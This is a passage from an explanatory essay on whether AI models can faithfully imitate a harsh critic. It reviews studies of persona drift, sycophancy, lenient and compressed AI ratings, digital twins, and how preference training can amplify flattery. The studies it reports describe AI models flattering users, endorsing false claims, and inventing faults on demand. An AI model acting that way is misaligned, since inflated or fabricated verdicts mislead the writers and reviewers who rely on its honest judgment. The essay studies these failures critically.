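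As the novelist shows, most users push back rather than simply watch a scene. *RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play users who wanted things that the tested model's role forbade. One role was a game antagonist instructed to stay menacing and in character but to respect the player's safe word. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73% of the conversations. The two open models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, had the opposite problem and ignored the player's safety signals in about 60%.

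Those percentages would be lower in ordinary use, because the method searches for users who cause failures. Still, a model playing Pask could fail in either way. It might abandon her verdict as soon as the novelist protests, or keep mocking the chapter after the novelist has asked it to stop.

Among the other roles, failures clustered in those that required the model to withhold what the user wanted. Qwen3-32B, playing a tutor told never to give complete solutions, clearly broke that rule in 84% of conversations. Pask's role also requires withholding something the user wants, in her case praise.

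### Personas and flattery

A character can be perfectly in character and still flatter. Several experiments therefore vary the persona and measure sycophancy instead of acting.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 personas, ranging from a private equity partner who strips companies of their assets to a therapist for victims of abuse. To measure how agreeable each persona was, they had the model fill in a standard personality questionnaire on the persona's behalf. They then gave the model 4,950 opinions on subjects such as diet and immigration, each with a request for agreement such as "Don't you agree?" They scored agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

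In 9 of the 13 small models, more agreeable personas agreed with users more. The correlation reached 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. The largest difference between the agreeable and disagreeable halves of the personas was 1.28 standard deviations, in OLMo 3 7B. (The paper's abstract gives 2.33 for another model, but the results put that model at 0.46.)

A disagreeable persona reduces flattery, but in the same nine models, having any persona at all often reduced it more than making the persona disagreeable did. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 36% as a plain assistant, 9% with the more agreeable half of the personas and 1% with the less agreeable half. Shah and colleagues suggest that a persona gives the model a position from which to disagree. In one model, Gemma 3 1B, however, personas raised the score from 37% to 59%.

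Part of this has a simpler explanation, which is that a persona comes with its own opinions. A private equity partner who rejects a user's view of wealth may be expressing his own view, which tells us little about whether he would be honest about the user's business plan. The experiment measures agreement with opinions that have no right answer, whereas a critic has to judge a piece of work. A persona that disagreed with everybody would get a perfect score but be useless as a critic.

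Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, used false claims instead, so that agreeing was always a mistake. Users stated common misconceptions with confidence, and the researchers counted how often the model went along. They tried seven conditions on two models, and these are the most relevant:

| Persona | Amazon Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15% |
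| Agreeable | 35% | 15% |
| Extraverted | 50% | 15% |
| Sceptical | 5% | 15% |

The sceptical persona cut Nova Lite's sycophancy from 30% to 5% and made no difference to Claude. Each figure is based on only 20 answers, so Nova Lite went from six mistakes to one. The sceptic's prompt also told the model to "prefer correctness over politeness", which is closer to an instruction not to flatter than to a personality. Because every claim in the test was false, a sceptic who also rejected true claims would have got the same result.

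Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, dealt with that last problem, and dispensed with the prompt as well. While a model works, its internal state is a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers took a direction $v$ that separates the model playing a sceptic from the model playing its usual assistant, and added some of it at one layer partway through the model:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

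The number $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. They pushed two models towards sceptics, judges and devil's advocates, and asked them philosophical questions after telling them which answer the user favoured. Pushing towards the sceptic reduced agreement with the user by about 10 percentage points in Gemma 2 27B, which started at 60%, and by 18 in Qwen 3 32B, which started at 84%. This was about as effective as pushing along a direction made specifically to reduce sycophancy.

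The Qwen model steered towards a sceptic still got all 16 facts right when given eight true statements and eight false ones, so it hadn't become a contrarian. The version steered towards a judge also got all 16 right. The test was small and another AI marked it, but it is the right kind of test because it checks whether the doubts are justified.

In Qwen, random pushes of the same size also reduced the model's preference for the user's answer on average, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the model. A role's name also does not reliably predict its effect inside a model. Steering towards a "contrarian" reduced agreement in Gemma, but in Qwen the researchers had to steer away from the contrarian to reduce it.

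In one of their examples, steering changed the model's tone but not its verdict. A user speaking as the philosopher John Locke argued that all knowledge comes from experience. Gemma normally flattered him and agreed. When steered towards the sceptic, it replied that it "must respectfully disagree", but it still chose the same one of the two answers on offer. Kelkar and colleagues did not systematically test flattering praise, so it is still unknown whether steering would change a verdict on a chapter.

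### Whether the severity lasts

These experiments mostly use short exchanges, but a novelist writing thirty chapters may keep one conversation going for weeks. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to a persona over more than 100 rounds of conversation. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000. The user interviewed the character in half the conversations and asked for practical help in the rest, such as a recipe or a plan for a trip to Lyon.

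The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each one. The models' knowledge of the character, their style and their consistency all declined as the conversation went on, and they declined faster when the user had tasks to get done. Larger models also declined, but less.

The models went back to behaving like the ordinary assistant rather than becoming random. Their answers to personality questionnaires moved away from the character's and towards those the same models gave with no persona. By the end, the researchers found 41% fewer word patterns that distinguished the character from the assistant.

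Reviewing chapters is a task, so Pask would probably fade at the faster rate. If the model is by default more encouraging than she is, her verdicts will get kinder as the conversation goes on, even if the writing stays the same. A novelist who sees chapter 25 get a warmer reception than chapter 2 will naturally conclude that the writing is improving. This is a guess, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues didn't measure verdicts, but the novelist can easily check it by sending chapter 2 again in a new conversation with the same instructions.

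A hundred rounds is also longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large public collection of chatbot logs. This kind of drift poses little risk to someone who asks for a single review.

Real people change as well, so a consistent portrayal isn't always faithful. *ArcANE* (2026), a newer test with 570 character arcs from novels, scores whether a model's portrayal fits a particular point in the story. It reports that models did best when they had an account of how the character develops, especially in situations the book doesn't contain, where retrieving passages from it wasn't enough. An AI relying on a critic's archive might have the same problem if she has mellowed since she wrote her funniest reviews.

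### Severity on demand

The obvious remedy for a soft critic is to tell the model to be harsher. It works, in the sense that the marks go down. Song, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, had six models mark 600 Korean essays from 1 to 5, first with a neutral prompt and then with a prompt that told them to be strict. They compared the marks with the average of two human markers:

| Marker | Average mark | Typical error | Agreement on ranking |
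|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 3.49 | – | – |
| Neutral prompt | 3.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Strict prompt | 2.73 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The typical error is the root mean square error, which measures how far the model's marks are from the human ones. Agreement on ranking is a correlation, which would be 1 if the model put the essays in the same order as the human markers.

The strict prompt made the marks much lower and no more discerning. A rough calculation shows how little else it changed. The square of the error is the sum of two parts, the square of the average shift and the scatter that remains once the shift is taken out:

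$$\text{error}^2 = \text{shift}^2 + \text{scatter}^2$$

With the neutral prompt, the average shift from the human marks is 0.14, which leaves a scatter of about 0.63. With the strict prompt, the shift is 0.75 and the scatter is about 0.62. These figures treat the six models as one. Nearly all of the strict prompt's extra error came from lowering marks by about 0.6.

When Song and colleagues paired a strict judge with a lenient one and let them discuss each essay and revise their marks, the average mark was 2.90, still well below the human average, and the agreement on ranking fell to 0.42.

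The human markers weren't harsh. If the target had been somebody like Pask, whose marks are low, the strict prompt would have brought the model's average closer to hers, but not necessarily its verdicts on individual chapters. Suppose that Pask gives five chapters 1, 1, 2, 2 and 5 stars, and a model gives them 3, 4, 3, 3 and 3. Told to be harsher, the model takes one star off each, which lowers its average to 2.2, the same as hers. But it still gives its highest mark to the second chapter, which she hated, and it gives only 2 stars to the fifth, the only one she loved.

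A model that is harsh when told to be "strict" isn't necessarily portraying Pask accurately, because that instruction doesn't specify how harsh she is, let alone which chapters she would be harsh about.

Asking a model for expertise instead of strictness has a similar weakness. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026) compared scientific reviews by people with reviews by Gemma, a Google model. Human reviewers scored 1.58 on a measure of how elaborate their arguments were, and Gemma scored 1.77. Prompting Gemma to review as an expert raised its score to 2.96, further from the human score. On most measures, the prompt didn't make Gemma's criticisms more like an expert's.

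A model told to find fault may invent faults. The clearest example is a small pilot by a machinist who posts on the forum LessWrong as Corbinuw. After a long conversation about philosophy and physics, Corbinuw asked several chatbots to assess the user's side of it, wording the request in ten different ways and starting a new session each time. Asked to grade the conversation like a teacher, Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave it 9.5 out of 10 and called it one of the strongest student dialogues it had seen. Asked to be maximally critical, Grok gave the same conversation 4, citing "no real interest in technical details", although the conversation included a technical exchange about the radiation left over from the Big Bang and the formation of the first atomic nuclei.

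The drop from 9.5 to 4 could reflect stricter standards, since a harsh marker may fairly give a low mark to something a generous one admires. But stricter standards don't explain the missing interest, which the transcript contradicts.

The pilot is weak evidence about how often this happens. It covered two of Corbinuw's own conversations and three chatbots, and Claude, one of the three, also helped extract the scores. The wording of the request explained between 71% and 95% of the variation in the chatbots' scores, but it also explained 33% and 56% of the variation for two people who took the same test.

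Corbinuw also tested a possible remedy, in which each chatbot first wrote down its conclusions about the user and then answered the ten questions from that summary alone. The share of variation due to wording fell from 95% to 63% for Claude and fell only slightly for Grok, but it rose for ChatGPT. The remedy therefore didn't reliably reduce the effect of wording, though settling the verdict before choosing a voice for it is a sensible idea.

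Some ways of scoring models would miss an invented fault. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) uses a rubric for a "sharply critical" style that gives full marks to a response that is consistently critical and highlights flaws, so a response could earn them with made-up flaws. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) proposes a better approach, scoring how well a model embodies a role separately from how many unsupported specifics it adds.

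The novelist can do something similar by asking Pask to quote the lines she objects to. If Pask calls the mother's letters sentimental and the chapter contains no letters, the model has invented a fault because it was told to find one. Vaguer complaints, such as calling the prose lifeless, are harder to check, and a model told to be harsh can make any number of them about any chapter.

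## Comparisons between simulated people and the real ones

Tests with fictional characters can only show whether a portrayal seems right, because there is no real verdict to check it against. With Pask, a researcher could have her read the novelist's chapter and compare her verdict with the one a model gave in her name.

### How to test an imitation of Pask

The test needs works that Pask has judged and that are not in the model's training data. A researcher could ask her to rate twenty unpublished manuscripts from one to five stars and review each in a paragraph. The model would get the same manuscripts, along with some of her old reviews, and predict her ratings. Published books would make a weaker test, because the training data might include what Pask or other critics wrote about them.

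Researchers can't easily be sure what a model's training data included. For *Prestige over merit*, a study of bias in AI peer review, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose ten papers whose published versions came out after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The model still identified who had really written six of them, because drafts or press coverage had reached its training data. The researchers had to alter the titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify the writers.

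Two more sets of ratings would help to interpret the result. Having Pask rate some of the manuscripts again a few months later would show how consistent she is, and an imitation can hardly agree with her more than she agrees with herself. Having the same model rate the manuscripts with no mention of Pask would show how much her name and reviews add. The model might agree with her on some manuscripts without either, because some are so bad that any reader would give them one star.

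Comparing the written reviews is harder. Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026), in *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, showed four AI judges pairs of photo critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which was more useful. GPT-4o preferred the critiques by two small models in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 preferred them in 9% to 12%. The judges agreed far more on how similar the two critiques were in substance, so it is safer to ask how similar Pask's reviews and her imitation's are in substance than which are more useful.

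### Leniency, rank agreement and range compression

Let $c_i$ be the critic's rating of work $i$, $s_i$ the simulation's rating of it, and $n$ the number of works. Leniency is the average difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - c_i)$$

A positive $L$ means that the simulation is too kind.

Rank agreement is how far the simulation puts the works in the critic's order. Researchers usually measure it with a correlation:

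$$r = \frac{\sum (c_i - \bar{c})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum (c_i - \bar{c})^2 \, \sum (s_i - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the two averages. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The formula gives Pearson's correlation when applied to the ratings and Spearman's when applied to their ranks.

Range compression is the tendency of simulated ratings to bunch together, so that very low and very high ones disappear. The ratio of the two standard deviations measures it:

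$$K = \frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_c}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the simulation's ratings are less spread out than the critic's.

In this invented example, a critic and her simulation rate five works:

| Work | Critic | Simulation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| B | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 3 | 4 | +1 |
| Average | 3.0 | 4.2 | +1.2 |

The correlation is $5/\sqrt{10 \times 2.8} \approx 0.94$, or 0.95 using ranks. A study that reported only this number would make the imitation look excellent. But the simulation's ratings are 1.2 stars too high on average, and their standard deviation is 0.75 against the critic's 1.41, so $K$ is about 0.53. A writer who sent out every work the simulation gave at least four stars would send four, and the critic would have approved of two.

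The simulation's extra stars also go mostly to the worst works. A straight line fitted to the ratings has a slope of $r \times K \approx 0.5$, so for each star the critic's rating drops, the simulation's drops by only about half a star. It rates the works she liked least two stars too high and matches her rating of the one she liked most.

A simulation can rate bad work too highly even if the model has no tendency to flatter. Suppose critics give a set of books three stars on average and Pask gives them two. A model that had no information about Pask and always predicted the average rating would be one star too lenient. The researcher could check whether flattery is the cause by running the same test on a generous critic who gives the books four stars on average. A model that defaults to the average rating would be one star too harsh when simulating that critic, while a model that flatters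 users would be too lenient for both critics.

A few real verdicts can correct much of the error. In the example, subtracting 1.2 stars from every simulated rating removes the leniency but leaves the compression, so work C gets 1.8 stars and work D gets 3.8. Using the line that best predicts the critic's ratings from the simulated ones also stretches the ratings, and brings every prediction within about two-thirds of a star of the critic's rating. This slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the line was fitted to the same five works. No correction of this kind can separate works B and D, because the simulation gave both five stars.

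### Experts and reviewers that researchers have simulated

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI simulation of a famous critic is more lenient than the real critic. Casey Newton could tell that Grammarly's version of Kara Swisher was unlike her, but nobody had the real Swisher and the simulated one rate the same articles.

In the best-known experiment on a named expert, experts on Daniel Dennett's work could tell his answers from GPT-3's only about half the time. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on Dennett's writings (continued its training on them), and they showed 425 people its answers without picking out the good ones. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, they had Dennett's permission and chose him partly because he was alive and, unlike Kant, could comment on the results.

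Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to do much better. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts.

The test measured whether people could recognise Dennett, and none of its questions involved judging anybody's work. An imitation of Pask could pass it and still rate work two stars too high. The design would be more useful here if Pask and the model reviewed the same ten chapters, and readers were asked whether the two reviews of each chapter recommend the same thing.

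Studies that predict ordinary reviewers' ratings come closer to the right measurement. Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, gave eight models five past reviews by a user of a film, book or recipe site and asked them to predict that user's rating of another item. Including the text of the reviews along with the scores improved the predictions. For OpenAI's o3, it raised the correlation with real film ratings by 0.147 and reduced the typical error by 13%. Actual reviews also worked better than a general description of the user's tastes.

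The predictions, however, covered too narrow a range. On a ten-point scale for films, Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, mostly predicted sixes and sevens. When it was asked to write the user's review before giving the rating, its predictions spread out and came closer to the real pattern. Adding the instruction "Let's think step by step" narrowed them again, possibly because the model listed the user's likes and dislikes and settled on a rating in between. When a user's real rating fell outside the range of the five examples, the models usually failed to predict it, so a model that has seen only Pask's most negative reviews might not predict a rave.

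The novelist could use two of these methods by pasting in several of Pask's reviews instead of a description of her, and by asking for the review before the stars. These changes might not fix the leniency. Writing the review first improved Gemma's ranking of films but slightly increased its typical error. On books and recipes, where most ratings were near the maximum, the models did worse than simply predicting each user's average.

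Ryu and Yanaka predicted one new rating per user, so their correlations mostly show whether a model can tell users and films apart, but not whether it would rate many works too kindly when impersonating one reviewer.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model given data about one real person to predict that person's answers. The largest test, by Peng and colleagues, found the weak correlations given earlier as a reason not to speak in Pask's name. They built twins of people who had answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and habits of thought. Nineteen new preregistered studies then compared a total of 1,784 of these people with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as how likely they were to apply for a job or share an article.

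For each outcome, the researchers calculated accuracy as one minus the average gap between person and twin, as a share of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins', and repeated both calculations with less information in the prompt:

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
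|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The earlier answers added almost nothing to the base model's accuracy. They improved the correlation more, but at 0.20 it is still weak. Most of the results come from GPT-4.1. The researchers also tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.23.

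These correlations compare people on one question at a time. They measure how well twins predict who will answer higher than whom, whereas a test of Pask would measure how well a model predicts which of many works she will prefer. The second task may be easier. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found correlations that were mostly below 0.30 across people but medium to large across the questions answered by one person.

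That difference is less encouraging than it looks, because some questions get higher answers from nearly everyone. A twin can therefore do well on one person's answers by predicting what people in general would say. Similarly, a model could put manuscripts in roughly Pask's order just by sorting them by quality. Only a comparison with the same model's ordinary ratings would show whether it had captured anything particular to her.

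Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers. One is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins were supposed to represent. Another is stereotyping. Twins built from hundreds of answers still responded much like twins that had only demographic facts. An imitation of Pask might likewise draw on newspaper critics in general.

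Representation bias means that the twins were more accurate for some groups than others, in this case people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. Under ideological biases, Peng and colleagues report that the twins were more trusting of other people and more accepting of hiring by algorithm than their human counterparts were. The twins also rated creative ideas lower if they came from a human. The last distortion, hyper-rationality, is a tendency to know too much and reason too well. If Pask never notices when a narrator is unreliable, a faithful imitation has to miss it too, which a model may find difficult.

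The correlations were also lower when one answer was more socially acceptable than the others, and when the question called for a positive or negative evaluation. Both conditions apply to a harsh verdict on a beginner's chapter, since it is a negative evaluation and a kinder answer would be more socially acceptable.

Insufficient individuation matters most for someone like Pask, because her verdicts are far from average. Zhang and Ma found the pattern from the five-work example in all 17 of their decision tasks: the lower a person's real answer, the more the twin tended to overestimate it, relative to the twin's other errors. In their personality tests, giving the twin information relevant to the question reduced the problem, and a relevant selection worked almost as well as all the information they had. So for a chapter about a family, a few of Pask's reviews of family novels might help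 nearly as much as her whole archive.

### Unusual people and unusual tastes

Two papers from November 2026 look more closely at people who differ from the average. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as each person.

GPT-4's error on openness to experience, measured on a five-point scale, was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group and 1.1 for the least open. Its average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. But most of the group were very open, so a model that assumed everyone was would have a low average error. Two of the smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

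Agreeableness was a partial exception. GPT-4's answers improved when it had the posts, especially for the least agreeable quarter of people. Low agreeableness is probably the trait closest to a critic's severity. This evidence is limited because all four models are now old and a personality test doesn't involve judging anyone's work.

Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, tested judgments of work using three collections of photographs and paintings that individual viewers had rated. For each viewer, they wrote a short profile from facts such as age, education and experience of art, then asked a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to rate the pictures as that viewer. In one example, a real viewer gave a photograph 1 out of 10 and every simulated viewer gave it 8.

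The simulated ratings were mostly above the human average and more concentrated. The model's most common rating made up 34% to 56% of its ratings, compared with 5% to 30% for people. For about half of the photographs, every simulated viewer gave exactly the same rating. Correcting the ratings against real ones cut the error in predicting a picture's average rating by 42% to 66%. After the same correction, the model did slightly better without a profile than with one when rating photographs. It did slightly better with a profile when rating paintings, but the prompts there also differed in other ways.

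A separate analysis compared two ways of predicting how a viewer's ratings would differ from other viewers' ratings. The viewer's own ratings of other pictures explained 18% to 31% of the variation, while the full profile explained none. This suggests that a short list of works with Pask's star ratings would be a better guide to her severity than a biography.

The simulated viewers also wrote comments, which reflected their profiles better than their ratings did. In all three collections, a simple program could predict one fact in the viewer's profile from the comments alone better than chance. It predicted experience of art or photography for the two collections of photographs, and interest in art for the paintings. In one of the collections of photographs, the profile affected the comments without making the ratings more faithful. The program succeeded there, but the simulated ratings differed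 between levels of experience in the opposite direction from the real ones.

Qwen2-VL-7B is a small model from 2024, and the researchers used only its most likely rating each time, which hides any effect of the profiles too small to change that rating. A current model given a page of Pask's reviews might do much better. It would still need testing on the works she disliked, because an average over all her ratings could hide its failures there.

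### How generous models are by default

If an imitation of Pask drifts towards the model's own judgment, its leniency depends on how generous that judgment is. Much of the evidence comes from AI reviews of scientific papers, which don't imitate anyone in particular.

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, collected 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, in the versions that the human reviewers saw. Three models reviewed them with the conference's guidelines and no access to the web. The researchers compared the scores and also counted reviews containing phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication":

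| Reviewer | Average score | Correlation with human average | Reviews with such phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 | – | 44 of 192 (23%) |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.62 | 16 of 50 (32%) |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.9 | 0.13 | 21 of 50 (42%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.01 | 47 of 50 (94%) |

GPT-5 resembles the simulation in the five-work example. It ranked the papers fairly well but scored them 2.5 points too high. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.0, against 1.9 for individual human reviews. That comparison exaggerates how compressed GPT-5's scores were, because the human figure also includes disagreement between reviewers about the same paper. The published figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.25 for the papers' average human scores, so GPT-5's spread was roughly four-fifths as wide. The other two models were more lenient, and their scores were almost unrelated to which papers people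 preferred.

The phrases are weaker evidence than the scores. GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and the human reviews 454, so GPT-5 had over seven times as much room to use one of the phrases. Length could explain GPT-5's rate, but Llama's is too high for that.

GPT-5's typical review raised 36 concerns, compared with 11 in a human review, and it found 46% of the problems that human reviewers had raised and that the researchers' analysis classed as essential. But it didn't lower its scores to match. An imitation of Pask could likewise list every fault in the chapter and still give it four stars, so a novelist who sees a long list of faults shouldn't assume that the rating is severe.

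Other studies of peer review also found that AI ratings were lenient and compressed into a narrow range. In *GUIDE* (2025), human reviewers gave an average score of 5.13 with a variance of 1.46, while GPT-4o-mini scored nearly every paper alike, with an average of 6.40 and a variance of 0.10. Howell and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, in which reviews written entirely by AI had severely compressed ratings and those written with its help were more lenient.

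Asking a model for a negative review doesn't necessarily produce a very low score. In *Gen-Review* (2025), a model told to be negative rejected every paper, but its most common score was 4 out of 10, which means "Ok, but not good enough" on the conference's scale. When told to be positive, it almost always gave an 8 or a 9. If Pask would give a chapter one star, a model told to be negative may still give it two.

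Evidence from photography suggests that stronger models are more likely to identify faults. Ghiasvand and colleagues collected 1,227 photographs from a Reddit forum where people ask for criticism, each with three critiques by other users. The smaller models tested gave positive responses that explained likely flaws as deliberate choices, while the strongest, including GPT-5.5, identified the flaws.

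But even the strongest models rarely made the same points as the human critics. They commented on nearly everything, mentioning composition in more than 97% of their critiques, while people mentioned it in 48%. When the models were given only the title and description, their critiques resembled the human ones almost as closely, so most of the resemblance didn't depend on the photograph. A critic with Pask's habits would pick out the brother's late arrival and leave the rest. An imitation that gives equal space to the furniture, the dialogue, the punctuation and the title could be accurate on each point and still obscure her verdict.

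Some recent evidence, however, shows little or no overall leniency. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro review 100 papers by human researchers. The real reviewers' scores averaged about 5.4, and the models' averages ranged from 5.4 to 5.7. Any of three differences from the ICLR 2026 comparison could explain this result: the models were newer, the papers were better on average, and each model could revise its scores once after a simulated author reply.

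The models were also too harsh on one kind of work. Li, Gu and colleagues took papers about the failures and risks of AI and paired each with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. All three models scored the papers about failures 0.3 to 0.5 points lower. The researchers suspect that training towards positive responses leads models to penalise writing that dwells on harm. Nobody has shown that this applies to fiction. If it does, a chapter about a dead mother's house might get a lower rating because of its sadness rather than Pask's severity.

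The models scored AI-written papers 0.1 to 0.3 points higher than human papers on the same topics. But in the 15 pairs where the models had most favoured the AI's paper, human judges chose the human paper 57% of the time and the AI's 33%. Even having an AI reword 40% of a human paper, without changing its content, raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. So if a novelist has a chatbot polish a chapter before asking for Pask's opinion, the imitation might rate the chapter higher even though the real Pask wouldn't like it better.

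## How training on user approval softens criticism

Models often rate work more generously than human reviewers do, and preference training may be part of the reason. If people slightly prefer soft reviews to harsh ones, this training can turn a model that usually gives Pask's real verdict into one that usually flatters in her name.

### From choices to a softer review

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, which produces a starting version. This version writes pairs of replies to many requests, and people choose the reply they prefer from each pair. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every reply a score, called a reward, that accounts for those choices. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

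$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two replies and $r$ is the reward. Adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing, so only the difference between them matters.

Suppose that the model, asked to review the novelist's chapter as Pask, writes either the harsh reply ("Bin it") or the flattering one ("An assured debut"). Call the flattering one the soft review. If raters prefer it 60% of the time, the gap is

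$$r_{\text{soft}} - r_{\text{harsh}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41.$$

Next, the developer trains the model to write replies with high rewards, but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting version. The penalty is a weight $\beta$ multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have shifted. Without it, the model could drift towards strange replies that the reward model scores highly by mistake, or give everyone the same high-scoring answer. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

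$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting version's probability of writing reply $y$, $\pi^*$ is the trained model's, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Say that the starting version writes nine harsh reviews for every soft one when it plays Pask, and that $\beta$ is 0.1. Dividing the reward gap by 0.1 multiplies it by ten, so the odds of a soft review rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58:

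$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{soft})}{\pi^*(\text{harsh})} = \frac{1}{9} \times 1.5^{10} \approx 6.4$$

The trained model gives the novelist the soft review about 86% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the harsh one.

The result depends heavily on the penalty. With $\beta$ at 1, the same raters would raise the share of soft reviews only from 10% to 14%. Real training also doesn't fully reach the ideal solution, and a real model has far more than two possible reviews to choose from. The example shows that a mild preference can have a large effect, but it can't be used to predict the size of the effect in any particular chatbot.

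### What the raters reward

The 60% figure rests on an assumption about the raters, which is that they choose the review they like better and ignore whether Pask would have written it. Changing what they reward changes the outcome, here with $\beta$ at 0.1 and the same starting odds:

| Raters who prefer the soft review | Change in the odds of a soft review | Soft reviews after training |
|---|---|---|
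| 40% | divided by 58 | 0.2% |
| 50% | none | 10% |
| 55% | multiplied by 7.4 | 45% |
| 60% | multiplied by 58 | 86% |

If 60% of raters valued fidelity enough to prefer the harsh review, training would almost eliminate the soft one. Even a small minority of raters who value fidelity could prevent the softening. If one rater in six always chose the more faithful review and the rest still preferred the soft one 60% of the time, the two reviews would be chosen equally often.

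But raters can reward fidelity only if they recognise it. Most of them have probably never read Pask, and the harsh review may look to them like a chatbot being rude. A developer could show them several of her real reviews first. Rewarding harshness itself would make the model too severe when playing a generous critic.

A preference for tact could also lead to inaccurate verdicts. If a tactful reply and a harsh one both say that a chapter fails, raters might reasonably choose the tactful one. A reward model trained on many such choices may learn to favor gentler replies, and then give a high reward to a flattering reply with the wrong verdict.

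*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives general conditions under which this kind of training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the procedure described above.) A novelist who writes "I think this is ready for agents" about a bad chapter is expressing such a belief. Under light training, endorsement increases if replies that endorse the belief have a higher average reward than replies that correct it. Under heavier training, a few replies with extremely high rewards can determine whether endorsement increases, whatever the averages are.

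The increase also depends on how often the starting version already endorses the belief. If it gave the soft reply to only one in a thousand requests for a Pask review, the training in the example would raise that rate to only about 5%. A prompt that makes Pask's judgment clear, for instance by including her old reviews, might therefore prevent much of the softening.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues tested factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average reward. When the researchers had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those questions and fell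 on the others. Rewards from human preferences can therefore also make a model more honest, and in this test they favoured correction on most questions. But raters may find it harder to recognise mistaken praise for a chapter than a factual error, because a factual question has a right answer.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the two-review example, the smallest penalty that prevents softening is 0.41, which equals the reward gap. But to apply the penalty, the developer would need a program that recognises when a review is kinder than Pask's would be, and building one would require many of her verdicts.

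### How strongly people prefer flattery

The best-known early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, in which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants to comment on poems, arguments and solutions to math problems. The assistants commented more positively on the same poem when the prompt included "I really like the poem" or "I wrote the poem", and more negatively when it included "I really dislike the poem". Those assistants are now obsolete, but the test resembles the novelist's situation because both involve feedback on a piece of work.

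To test whether human choices encourage this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of replies from a public dataset of raters' choices. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But no single quality changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful replies also had an advantage. Training also had mixed effects. Biased feedback increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with a reward model, but it was already present before that stage, so earlier stages must have contributed.

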